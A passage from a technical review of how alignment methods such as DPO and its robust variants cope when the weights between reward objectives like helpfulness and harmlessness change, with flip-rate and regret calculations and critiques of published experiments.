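| Answering safe requests that sound dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Following ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |

On the first test, the two kinds of specialist must disagree on at least 95% of pairs, so an experimenter who mixed them could flip nearly every label in that test by changing the weights enough. More surprisingly, the last row shows that they also disagree about ordinary requests.

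Part of this disagreement probably comes from the training data. Helpfulness comparisons contain little evidence that refusing can be right, so a model trained only on them has to extrapolate when it scores responses to dangerous requests. People who care mostly about helpfulness might still want an assistant to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The models were also small by current standards.

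The mixed models, which were trained on both kinds of data, kept only 62% of the correct judgments that at least one specialist had made on safety tests, and 57% on helpfulness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that the objectives interfere with each other. The measure is harsh, however, because when two specialists give opposite answers, one of them is right on almost every pair. The share of judgments kept is therefore close to the mixed models' ordinary accuracy, which was 61% on the safety tests.

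Their evidence from inside the networks is more direct. The neurons most active in the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen ones. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons important to only one specialist lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model, the two specialists' activity tended to push its accuracy in opposite directions on safety tests, but this pattern hardly appeared on helpfulness tests. A single network trained on both objectives therefore does not simply average the two specialists, which is another reason to reweight separate reward models.

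The same two qualities are related differently in other reward models. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) used several of ArmoRM's scores to label the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and measured how the labels correlated. Labels based on safety and helpfulness were among the more correlated, while labels based on coherence were uncorrelated with the rest. One likely reason for the difference is that ArmoRM computes all its scores from the same internal features, whereas Tanwar and Atanasova's specialists never shared any training comparisons. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) also reports only mild trade-offs. It compares the directions in which training for each quality moves a language model's parameters, and finds them moderately similar. This similarity can't be used in the flip-rate formula, which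 requires a correlation between scores.

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call a pair of responses conflicting if at least two reward models prefer different responses. Among the pairs their method selected for labelling, 50–60% were conflicting on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, which has four objectives, 29–44% were conflicting, and on HelpSteer, which has five, 58–80% were.

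Independent rewards would conflict on 50% of pairs with two objectives, 88% with four and 94% with five. The UltraFeedback and HelpSteer objectives therefore agree much more than independent ones would, even though HelpSteer has the highest raw conflict rate. Helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF look independent or somewhat opposed. If the score differences were normally distributed, a conflict rate of 50–60% would correspond to a correlation between 0 and −0.3. The true correlations are probably higher, because the selection method favors conflicting pairs. A policy can't agree with both objectives on such a pair, so it always has something to learn from the label.

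Lee and colleagues found that their two reward models for summaries, one for stating the main point briefly and one for faithfulness to the original post, gave almost independent scores. They concluded that there was little trade-off, since a policy can often find summaries that do well on both. Yet moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 could still flip around 43% of labels on random pairs of summaries. The flip rate measures how much the preferences changed, but the harm to a trained policy may be much smaller.

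### What to report along with α

Two experiments can use the same weights and simulate shifts of very different sizes, even within one paper. In the emotion experiment by Xu and colleagues, anger and fear scores may well be negatively correlated, because most short texts express one or the other. One of their ArmoRM experiments trains with equal weight on helpfulness and correctness, then tests the policy on each separately. Raters seldom find an incorrect answer helpful, so the two scores are probably strongly correlated. If the score differences are normally distributed with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.95, moving from equal weights to helpfulness alone would flip only 5% of labels, so a good test result would only show that the method works on almost the same preferences it was trained on.

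An experimenter should therefore publish the standard deviation of each reward's score differences on the training pairs, the correlation between the rewards' score differences, and the share of labels that flip at each test weight. All three take seconds to calculate from existing scores. The typical size of the mixed score difference on the flipped pairs is also useful, because many labels can flip in a dataset full of near-ties even though the invented people hardly care which response they get. If the rewards conflict mainly on certain prompts, such as dangerous requests, separate figures for those prompts would show changes that an average over the whole dataset hides.

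An experimenter can also choose the flip rate directly. Son and colleagues built datasets in which a chosen share of the training pairs, from 50% to 100%, had different labels under an old and a new reward model. This fixes the size of the shift in advance, whatever the correlation and scale of the scores. But even 50% is more than the 43% produced by moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 with uncorrelated rewards, and filling a dataset largely with pairs on which the two models disagree changes the mix of prompts and responses the policy learns from.

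## What can be measured because the true preferences are known?

An experimenter has to judge a policy's responses by the new preferences to find out how badly a policy trained on the old ones serves people whose preferences have changed. A flip rate does not show this. Gold reward models make the judging easy, although some of the resulting measurements are less informative than they seem.

### What the experimenter gains

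A gold reward model can provide unlimited, repeatable labels, which is useful when training collects new labels in batches. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) studies this kind of training and uses a gold reward model partly because human labels may become inconsistent if the annotators change between batches. That inconsistency would be especially harmful in a study of changing preferences, because a change of annotators would look just like a change in priorities.

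The experimenter can also isolate the effect of the weight by relabeling the old pairs with a different weight and training again from the same starting model. Any difference between the two policies then comes from the weight or from randomness in training.

Testing at many weights takes almost no extra computation, because once the gold reward models have given a new response its two scores, r1 and r2, the mixed reward at any α is simple arithmetic. The experimenter also knows the new priorities, so they can train a second policy directly for the test weight to see how well a policy could have done. Nobody can do this for real people whose future priorities are still unknown.

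*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) scores a policy in two common ways, using a large reward model as the "Ground-Truth" judge. The first is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the policy's response scores higher than the starting model's. Experiments with changed weights mostly plot the average reward.

### Why average reward follows a straight line

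Take a trained policy, a fixed set of test prompts and a convex mix of r1 and r2. The test weight has no effect on which responses the policy writes, so averaging over prompts and responses gives

E[r_α] = α·E[r1] + (1−α)·E[r2] = E[r2] + α·(E[r1] − E[r2]).

This is a straight line in α. It starts at E[r2] when α = 0 and ends at E[r1] when α = 1.

Xu and colleagues test some of their policies at seven weights (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1). Each policy's seven results contain only two independent numbers, because they lie on a line except for sampling noise, which appears when the experimenter generates fresh responses for each weight. A policy that beats another at weights 0 and 1 must also beat it at the five weights in between, so those five wins add no independent evidence.

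Under convex mixing, the reward of any fixed policy is linear in α, even if the policy has had no preference training, so a straight decline is also no sign that a policy has fitted its training preferences too closely. Sahu and Wells infer "overoptimization on the training distribution" from the linear fall in their non-robust policies' rewards as α moves away from the training weight. But a reward that falls linearly as α moves in one direction from that weight must rise as α moves in the other.

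The slope is E[r1] − E[r2], which can be negative because r1 is harder to score well on. Suppose a policy's responses average 0.2 for anger and 0.6 for fear. Its mixed reward falls by 0.32, from 0.56 at α = 0.1 to 0.24 at α = 0.9. If the best policy for α = 0.9 averages only 0.3 for anger and 0.5 for fear, its mixed reward there is 0.32, so the change in priorities leaves the new population only 0.08 worse off than it would be under that policy. The remaining 0.24 of the fall comes from the low anger scores that any policy would get.

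Win rates can change nonlinearly with α. As α changes, each comparison between two fixed responses can switch winners at most once, at the weight where their mixed rewards are equal. The shape of the win-rate graph depends on where these switches occur, so testing at seven weights can provide more information than the two numbers that define a line. However, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

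### Why geometric mixing gives a curve

The geometric mix r1^α · r2^(1−α) equals r2 · (r1/r2)^α. With positive scores, this is exponential in α, or constant if r1 and r2 are equal. An average of such functions is generally a curve that bends upward. It has the same endpoints as the convex line, E[r2] and E[r1], but lies below it in between.

The amount of sag depends on how the two qualities are distributed among the responses. Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 0.5 on both qualities, while another writes responses scoring (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) equally often. Both policies average 0.5 on each quality, so their lines under convex mixing are identical. Under geometric mixing with equal weights, the first policy still scores 0.5, but the second scores 0.3, the square root of 0.09.

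This happens because the average of a nonlinear function usually differs from the function of the averages. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses the same problem for rewards collected over time, where applying a nonlinear rule to the total can give a different value from applying it at each step and adding the results. An experimenter can therefore reproduce the whole convex graph from E[r1] and E[r2], but needs the scores of individual responses for the geometric graph. A dip in the middle of the geometric graph could mean that the policy produces responses that score much higher on one reward than the other, even if it does equally well at both ends.

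### How much the old policy loses

Regret measures how much worse a policy does under the test weight than the best policy for that weight. "Best" here means best at the task that training sets, which includes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a test weight α, define

J_α(π) = E[r_α] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Call the policy that maximizes this π_α. As in the derivation of DPO, r_α = β log(π_α/π_ref) + β log Z_α, where Z_α does not depend on the response. Substituting this into J_α cancels the reference policy and leaves

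J_α(π) = β log Z_α − β·KL(π ‖ π_α),

a step that also appears in the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization*. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero only when π = π_α. The ideal policy for the training weight therefore has regret

β·KL(π_α0 ‖ π_α)

when people judge it at α. With more than one prompt, both formulas are averages over the prompts.

For small changes, there is a simpler version. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is (α0−α)·(r1−r2)/β, plus a constant for each prompt. When two distributions are close, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of that logarithm. Multiplying by β gives

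regret ≈ (α−α0)² · Var(r1−r2) / (2β).

The variance is over the responses that the old policy might give to the same prompt. If r1 − r2 is the same for all of them, changing α causes no regret. Otherwise, doubling a small change in α roughly quadruples the regret.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar variance formula for a policy trained on a reward that was estimated from too little data. The mathematics is the same whether the reward is wrong because data were scarce or because people have changed. In that setting, the quadratic relationship means that the data needed to reduce regret to a small value ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in earlier analyses. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) derives an upper bound on the loss from using one fixed set of weights when the right weights vary from prompt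 to prompt. The bound is proportional to the distance between the fixed weights and the right ones, so it is loose for small changes, where the true loss shrinks with the square of that distance.

An experimenter can also use the formula to check whether a planned test is too weak to detect the regret. Suppose β = 0.1 and r1 − r2 has a standard deviation of 0.3 across responses to the same prompt. Moving α by 0.1 then causes a regret of only about 0.0045. Sahu and Wells test their emotion policies on 64 prompts. If the mixed reward had a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, its average over 64 prompts would have a standard error of 0.025, more than five times the regret.

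The KL penalty doesn't depend on α, so J_α for a fixed policy is also a straight line in α. The best achievable value at each α is the maximum over all policies' lines, which forms a convex curve. The line for π_α0 touches this curve at α0 and lies below it at other values of α, and the vertical gap is the regret. A policy's reward and regret can therefore both rise as priorities change, because other policies would have gained even more.

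### Three answers to one question

We can calculate everything exactly in a small example. Suppose the burn question has three possible answers, r1 is the reward for thoroughness, and r2 is the reward for brevity. The thorough answer scores (2, 0), the brief answer scores (0, 2), and a balanced answer scores (1.2, 1.2). The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β = 0.5.

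At α0 = 0.1, people mostly want brevity. The mixed rewards are 0.2 for the thorough answer, 1.8 for the brief one and 1.2 for the balanced one. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives about 1.5, 36.6 and 11.0, so the ideal policy chooses the thorough answer 3% of the time, the brief one 75% and the balanced one 22%. Its average scores are 0.33 for thoroughness and 1.76 for brevity, so its average mixed reward is 1.62 at α = 0.1 and 0.47 at α = 0.9.

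A policy that always gives the balanced answer earns 1.2 at every weight. The table compares these policies with the untrained reference policy and with the ideal policy for each test weight.

| Average mixed reward | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference policy | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Ideal policy for α0 = 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| Ideal policy for the test weight | 1.62 | 1.09 | 1.62 |
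| Always the balanced answer | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

At α = 0.9, the old policy earns 1.14 less than the ideal one. Its regret is also 1.14, because the example is symmetrical and both policies are equally far from the reference policy. The approximation gives 0.68, so it is poor for a change this large. When α moves from 0.1 to 0.2, it gives 0.011, close to the true 0.012.

The balanced policy beats the ideal policy at α = 0.5 because the ideal policy has to stay close to the reference policy, and the table leaves out the penalty for moving away from it. With β = 0.5, always giving the balanced answer incurs a penalty of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for the policy trained at α0 = 0.1.

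Regret also depends on whether the policy samples its answers or always gives the one it ranks highest. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes regret for the whole randomized policy from "temperature-zero regret", which considers only the top-ranked response. In the example, the brief answer remains the best until α reaches 0.4, so a policy that always gives its top answer has no temperature-zero regret up to that point, whereas the randomized policy's regret has already reached 0.13. At α = 0.9, the temperature-zero regret is 1.6, since the brief answer scores 0.2 and the thorough one would score 1.8.

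### Hedging and being better at everything

Always giving the balanced answer earns 0.42 less reward than the policy trained for α0 = 0.1 if the old priorities still hold, and 0.73 more at α = 0.9. The two policies earn equal reward near α = 0.39, so the balanced policy is a hedge against priorities shifting past that point.

Whether that is a good trade depends on which changes are likely. Both graphs are straight lines, so someone unsure about the future weight needs only its expected value. If α is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its expected value is 0.5, and the balanced policy earns 1.20 on average while the original policy earns 1.04. If there is only a one-in-four chance that α becomes 0.9, the expected value is 0.3 and the original policy is better. Including the KL penalty would move the crossing point from 0.39 to 0.62, so an experimenter should state whether a graph includes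 it.

Under convex mixing, a policy that is better than another on both objectives has a higher line at every weight, including the training weight, so the two lines don't cross. The better policy does not sacrifice performance under the old priorities, so its advantage at the new weight is not evidence of hedging. This is a case of Pareto dominance, the standard term that *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* uses for a policy that is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one.

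Such an advantage may only reflect stronger optimization. In the burn example, a policy that gives the brief answer 71% of the time and the balanced answer 29% of the time averages 0.348 for thoroughness and 1.768 for brevity. Both figures are slightly higher than those of the ideal policy for α0 = 0.1, which chooses the thorough answer 3% of the time. The first policy achieves this by moving further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.50 instead of 0.44. A fair comparison between training methods should therefore report each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, or make the divergences equal.

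Convex mixing also undervalues some compromises. If the balanced answer scored (0.9, 0.9) instead of (1.2, 1.2), neither of the other answers would dominate it, but it would not have the highest mixed reward at any α. At equal weights, its mixed reward would be 0.9, while each of the others would get 1. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the general point that a policy can be undominated without being optimal for any weighted sum. Geometric mixing with equal weights would favor the (0.9, 0.9) answer.

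### The baselines a sound test needs

Comparing a trained policy with the reference policy, the model before preference training, shows whether that training still helps after people's priorities change. In the burn example, the reference policy earns 1.07 at every weight. The policy trained for α0 = 0.1 earns less than that once α exceeds 0.48, so people would then be better off with the reference policy. Without this baseline, a graph could show one method beating another but not that both do worse than no preference training.

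The untrained policy also helps with unequal scores. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. Doing this separately for r1 and r2 makes the untrained policy's line flat at zero, so the height of any other line shows what training gained or lost at that weight. The shift does not change the gap between any two policies under convex mixing.

Training a policy at each test weight shows how much reward was available. If the old policy earns 0.47 at the new weight, the loss is small when a policy trained for that weight earns 0.50 and large when it earns 1.62. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that the best possible trade-offs are unknown in practice, and they compare policies produced by the same training procedure. An experiment with changed weights should likewise use the same prompts, starting model, β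 and amount of training for every weight. Otherwise, the gap could come from better training instead of better-matched preferences.

Training all these policies takes a lot of compute, but averaging models can approximate them with less. Rame and colleagues train one model for each reward, starting from the same network, and then average the models' parameters in different proportions. With two rewards, two training runs provide a policy for every α. In summarization experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared these averaged models with models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards. On a measure of the gap to an ideal point, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 and the separately trained models 0.340 on news articles. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. An experimenter could use averaged models for most test weights and check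 one or two of them with a full training run.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sahu and Wells plot the mixed reward of an untrained policy or of a policy trained for each test weight. So their graphs can show which method scores higher at a given weight, but not how much of the available reward either method obtained.

Finally, each method needs several training runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining with the same data and settings but different seeds. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. Adding test prompts cannot reduce this variation, because they all test the same trained policy.

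*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is a useful template for experiments with changed preferences. It trains three language models on eleven mixtures of partisan preferences with five training procedures, including DPO, and repeats every run with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds in the models' agreement with Democratic preferences ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and procedure. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but this sensitivity would need to be measured separately for a robust variant of DPO.

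Comparing methods seed by seed can reveal differences that are hard to see from separate error bars. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), two ways of combining trained models each varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points across three seeds on a question-answering test, but the difference between them had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points. Within each seed, both methods combined the same trained components, so they shared most of the randomness. Ordinary and robust DPO runs that use the same seed share the data order but not the training steps, so their results may not be as strongly correlated.

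For a test with convex mixing, the experimenter should calculate E[r1] and E[r2] separately for each seed and draw one line per run. The errors at different weights are not independent, because a run that happens to produce more thorough answers without losing brevity will score higher at every nonzero weight on thoroughness. The plot then shows whether two methods' lines cross in every run or only in some, which seven separate error bars would not show.

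## What happened when models were tested under new weights?

A robust method that beats DPO under new weights may do so by giving up some performance under the old weights, or it may beat DPO under the old weights too. Published experiments show both patterns, and in one experiment the pattern depends on which language model the researchers trained.

None of the experiments in which the weights change only after training includes a policy trained for the new weights.

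### From fear to anger

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with two robust variants, WDPO and KLDPO, which differ in how they measure the distance between a data distribution and the training data. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and KLDPO uses the KL divergence. In the emotion experiment, they trained GPT-2 with each method on labels that gave fear nine times as much weight as anger. They then tested the models with the weight shifted towards anger.

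They report that DPO's average reward fell sharply as the weight on anger rose. The rewards of WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable across the range and were higher than DPO's under the changed weights. They describe the results for convex and geometric mixing the same way, and publish them as graphs without a table of values.

Their description doesn't make clear whether the lines cross. They write that DPO "performs best when the evaluation preference closely matches the training setup". This could mean that DPO beat the robust variants near α = 0.1, in which case the lines cross. It could also mean only that DPO did better near α = 0.1 than at other weights, and both robust lines could still be above DPO's at every weight.

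Under convex mixing, a flat line means that the policy's average fear and anger scores are equal, whether high or low. A policy that expressed neither emotion would have a flat line at zero. A policy that followed the training labels closely should write text that is more fearful than angry, so its line should slope downward. The stability of WDPO and KLDPO therefore suggests either that they moved less far towards fear than DPO did, or that they produced text expressing both emotions at once. The untrained reference policy might also have a fairly flat line, if the posts it imitates are angry about as often as they are fearful.

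Geometric mixing should make this change of priorities less harmful, even for ordinary DPO. If a completion has a fear score of 0.6 and α = 0.1, raising its anger score from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the convex mix only from 0.541 to 0.550, but the geometric mix from 0.40 to 0.50. Training on geometric labels therefore encourages a little anger even when people mostly want fear, and that anger becomes more valuable when the weights change.

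Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment with the same two emotions, training weight and mixing rules. They added REBEL, the method that learns from score differences, and three robust versions of it: W-REBEL, KL-REBEL and χ²-REBEL. χ²-REBEL measures the distance between distributions with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. They had the current policy write new completions in each of 40 rounds instead of using a fixed dataset. Each method learned from 64 pairs per round, or 2,560 in total.

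DPO and REBEL both earned high rewards at the training weight but lost reward steadily as α moved away from it. WDPO and KLDPO were modestly more robust than DPO, and W-REBEL and KL-REBEL showed larger gains in robustness. χ²-REBEL was the most stable, and Sahu and Wells describe its reward as high across the whole range.

The highest possible stable reward depends on the classifier, which the main text and appendix describe differently. In the main text, it scores each emotion separately, as in the original experiment. In the appendix, it learns to pick one emotion for each text, and the rewards are the probabilities it assigns to the emotions. Those probabilities add up to 1, so anger and fear cannot both exceed 0.5, and no flat line can be higher than 0.5 under convex mixing. A policy that wrote purely fearful text could earn 0.9 at α = 0.1. If the appendix is correct, a flat line must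 cross the line of any policy that earned more than 0.5 at the training weight, so a stable policy earns less reward than that policy under the old priorities.

The classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on joined posts does not have this limit, because it can give a text high scores for both anger and fear. A policy could therefore be stable at a high level without sacrificing either score.

Comparing REBEL with its own robust versions measures the benefit of robustness more fairly than comparing χ²-REBEL with DPO. The REBEL methods were all trained on exact score differences, while the DPO methods were trained on noisy sampled labels, so the comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of robustness.

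### From two qualities to one

The ArmoRM experiments by Xu and colleagues use longer and more realistic responses, and they make it easier to tell whether the lines cross. The first test raised and lowered the weight from 0.5 for three pairs of objectives: honesty and complexity, helpfulness and coherence, and truthfulness and complexity.

For honesty and complexity, they report that WDPO and KLDPO clearly outperformed DPO as the weight moved towards either objective alone. Because the lines are straight, those for WDPO and KLDPO must lie above DPO's at every weight, including the equal weights used in training. Their descriptions of the other two pairs don't rule out DPO's line crossing theirs. They call WDPO particularly robust for helpfulness and coherence, at both radii they tried, and report that both variants were notably more robust than DPO for truthfulness and complexity.

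In a second test, they judged policies by five measures separately: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. The three training pairs were slightly different this time:

| Objectives used in training | Test measures also used in training |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness and complexity | None |
| Helpfulness (UltraFeedback) and coherence | Coherence |
| Correctness and helpfulness (HelpSteer) | Correctness and helpfulness |

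ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores, and the test used the one learned from HelpSteer. Xu and colleagues describe three of the five measures as unseen in training, but this is true only for the last pair in the table.

The robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, beat DPO on all five measures, whichever pair of objectives the policies had trained on. When that pair was correctness and helpfulness, the measures included both training objectives. The robust policies scored higher on each, so they must also have earned a higher mixed reward at the training weight. DPO therefore did worse even when the priorities had not changed.

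This is surprising, because robust DPO should usually do a little worse than DPO under the original preferences. One possible explanation is that DPO trained for too long. All the policies in these tests trained for four epochs, or passes through the data, but in a separate experiment with general benchmarks, Xu and colleagues identified two as the best stopping point for DPO. It would have been useful to include a version of DPO that stopped after two epochs in the ArmoRM tests.

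The two papers show the five measures on radar charts, with one axis per measure and the area enclosed by the scores shaded. Sahu and Wells tell readers to treat a larger area as better overall alignment. But the area depends on the order of the axes, because it is proportional to the sum of the products of neighboring scores. For example, if a policy scores 1 on two measures and 0.5 on the other three, the sum is 2.5 when the two high scores are next to each other and 2.25 when they aren't, so reordering the axes can make the same policy look 10% worse. Comparing the methods one axis at a time avoids this problem.

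Sahu and Wells ran their own version of this test with 128 prompts and the same five measures. They report that DPO and REBEL did noticeably worse on the three measures not used in training (honesty, coherence and the overall score). WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of this performance, and the robust REBEL methods gained more. However, ArmoRM's scores have different typical values, so a low coherence score is not evidence that training harmed coherence unless the untrained model's score is available for comparison.

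The size of the shift in this experiment is also uncertain. Sahu and Wells describe the training objectives as equally weighted, but they also give the training weight as α0 = 0.1. They list three measures as unseen, so the policies were presumably trained on the other two, correctness and helpfulness. With the correlation of 0.95 assumed earlier for these two scores, moving from equal weights to either objective alone would flip about 5% of labels. Starting from α0 = 0.1, moving to the more heavily weighted objective alone would flip about 1%, and moving to the other would flip about 9%. All of these changes are small, but the largest is about nine times the smallest.

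Their third test replaces the invented preferences with human ones. The policies trained on HelpSteer2 prompts, with ArmoRM's overall score choosing the better response, and Sahu and Wells tested them on pairs from HH-RLHF that people had labelled. A policy wins on a pair if training has made the human-preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the win rates were:

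| Method | Ordinary | Wasserstein | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 73.5% | 74.1% | – |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.3% |

The reported margins of error range from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The methods ranked in the same order on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, from 72.9% for DPO to 78.0% for χ²-REBEL. On the smaller model, χ²-REBEL scored 5.2 points higher than DPO. Switching from DPO to REBEL accounts for 1.7 of those points, and making REBEL robust accounts for the other 3.5.

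These win rates are high for policies that never trained on HH-RLHF. Even Oprea and Bâra's models, which did train on it, predicted its labels only moderately well. The test also changes the prompts and the source of the preferences at the same time, and no weight measures the size of the change. The results are evidence that the robust methods carry over well to another dataset, but they don't establish whether the methods would cope if people came to value safety more.

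### Ranking pairs after the weights are reversed

Jian and Yang measured how often policies still ranked pairs of responses correctly after the weight on anger rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Their method, TPO, combines protections against changes in the mix of groups, the prompts, and the labels. They also tested each protection separately, along with WDPO and Dr.DPO, a robust variant designed for noisy data.

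The average accuracies for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, were:

| Method | Old preferences (α = 0.2) | New preferences (α = 0.8) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.9% | −3.9 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.8% | 82.2% | −2.6 |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.0% | −0.9 |
| TPO, group protection only | 84.9% | 82.3% | −2.6 |
| TPO, prompt protection only | 85.9% | 85.0% | −0.9 |
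| TPO, label protection only | 85.6% | 83.3% | −2.4 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0% | 85.4% | −1.5 |

On this model, WDPO was 2 points less accurate than DPO under the old weights but 1.1 points more accurate under the new ones. TPO with all three protections was slightly more accurate than DPO under the old weights and 2.5 points more accurate under the new ones.

WDPO appeared to protect against this shift on Qwen, but not on Llama-3.2-1B. On Llama, DPO's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.9%, while WDPO's fell from 87.5% to 85.3%, so DPO was more accurate under both sets of weights and lost less when they changed. TPO had the highest average accuracy on both models.

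It is unclear which part of TPO accounts for its gains. The label protection is designed for changed preferences, but used alone on Qwen, it beat DPO by only 0.35 points under the new weights. The prompt protection beat DPO by 2.1 points, although the prompts had not changed. Dr.DPO, which is designed to protect against noisy data, did worse than DPO under the new weights, by 0.7 points on Qwen and 4.0 on Llama.

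The new weights were also a surprisingly mild test. If score differences were uncorrelated and normally distributed, 34% of labels would flip. A policy that was right about 87% of the old labels would then be right about only 62% of the new ones, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to which labels flipped. The DPO policy was right about 83%, which implies a flip rate of about 5% under the same assumption. The true rate could be higher if DPO's mistakes were mostly on pairs whose labels flipped, as might happen with close pairs. Pairing the best of eight completions with the worst probably kept the rate down, because a large difference in the mixed score is less likely to reverse.

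Jian and Yang also tested the synonym replacements on their own. DPO's accuracy on Qwen fell to 83.2%, almost as far as it did under the new weights. On Llama, its accuracy fell by 0.9 points with the synonyms and by 1.8 points under the new weights.

On Qwen, DPO's accuracy on its worst of the six clusters of text rose from 77.8% to 78.2% when the weights changed. A shift in preferences should not normally help a policy trained on the old ones, so this rise is probably noise or a side effect of how the test selected its pairs. The results table has no margins of error, and differences as small as this 0.35-point rise can't be interpreted without them.

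### When the change is already in the data

In all the experiments described so far, training ends before the priorities change. Son and colleagues studied an easier problem that companies with several years of preference data might face. Each training pair has a date, preferences change partway through the collection period, and the aim is to satisfy the most recent ones. Some training labels already reflect the new preferences, so a method can succeed by relying on them without preparing for unseen changes.

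Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, gives older pairs less influence. The researchers divide the training data into 100 time steps and test the policy on preferences at step 101. NS-DPO multiplies the ordinary DPO loss on a pair from step t by

γ^(100−t),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a pair from step 100 counts in full, a pair from step 51 counts for 8% as much, and a pair from step 1 counts for 0.6%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

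One experiment used 10,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. PairRM, a model that compares two responses directly, labelled the pairs before a chosen change point, and ArmoRM labelled the rest, along with 500 test pairs. This changed the judge rather than the weights, since PairRM and ArmoRM are separate models that may differ in many ways.

The researchers used three change points. If the pairs are spread evenly over the time steps, the discount shifts the balance between old and new labels as follows:

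| First step with new labels | Share of pairs with new labels | Their share of the total weight (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

The researchers also varied how often the two models disagreed. When the models disagree on 95% of pairs and the change comes at step 81, only 24% of the training labels match ArmoRM's preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the opposite of what the test rewards. With the discount, matching labels make up 66% of the total weight.

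The policy was Llama-2-7B-chat, and accuracy was again the share of test pairs it ranked correctly. NS-DPO scored above the 50% expected from guessing in every setting, while ordinary DPO failed to learn the new preferences when most labels had changed. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. They also did equally well in a control experiment in which ArmoRM labelled all the data. The weight-change experiments had no such control.

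In another experiment, closer to a change of weights, Son and colleagues labelled 15,000 pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF with ArmoRM's helpfulness score before the change and its safety score afterwards. NS-DPO consistently beat ordinary DPO and IPO, a related training method that also ignores dates. Its advantage was larger when the change was more recent, because fewer pairs had up-to-date labels. Across the experiments with sudden changes, the largest gap between NS-DPO and the other methods was about 20 percentage points.

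They also tried a gradual change using the usual mixed reward, a weighted sum of the two scores. During data collection, the weight on helpfulness falls from 1 to 0 between steps 33 and 66 as the reward shifts to safety. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. The published formula for the transition appears to contain a mistake, because it starts from pure safety and ends at pure helpfulness, which would make the preferences jump at both ends. The accompanying description makes clear that they intended a smooth change from helpfulness to safety.

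For the sudden changes from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO had an advantage that a developer would often lack. The researchers set γ using the date of the change, t_cp:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − t_cp).

This gives γ ≈ 0.91 for a change at step 51 and γ ≈ 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, the outdated pairs together receive less than 1% of the total weight. The method therefore almost discards all the data collected before the change, which it can do only because the experimenter knows when the change happened. The UltraFeedback experiment is a better test in this respect, because it used γ = 0.95 for every change point.

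The language-model experiments did not test the obvious alternative of discarding old pairs, but a smaller simulation did. It used 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, and the invented preferences changed gradually between steps 34 and 66. NS-DPO was more than 80% accurate for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A method that used only the latest 33 steps eventually did about as well, but it needed more training. Windows long enough to include pairs from before or during the change made that method less accurate, so NS-DPO was less sensitive to a poor choice of setting.

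For a simple class of policies, Son and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much less reward NS-DPO gets than the best policy for the latest preferences. The bound grows with the square root of the total drift in the best policy's parameters and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs. If the drift stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

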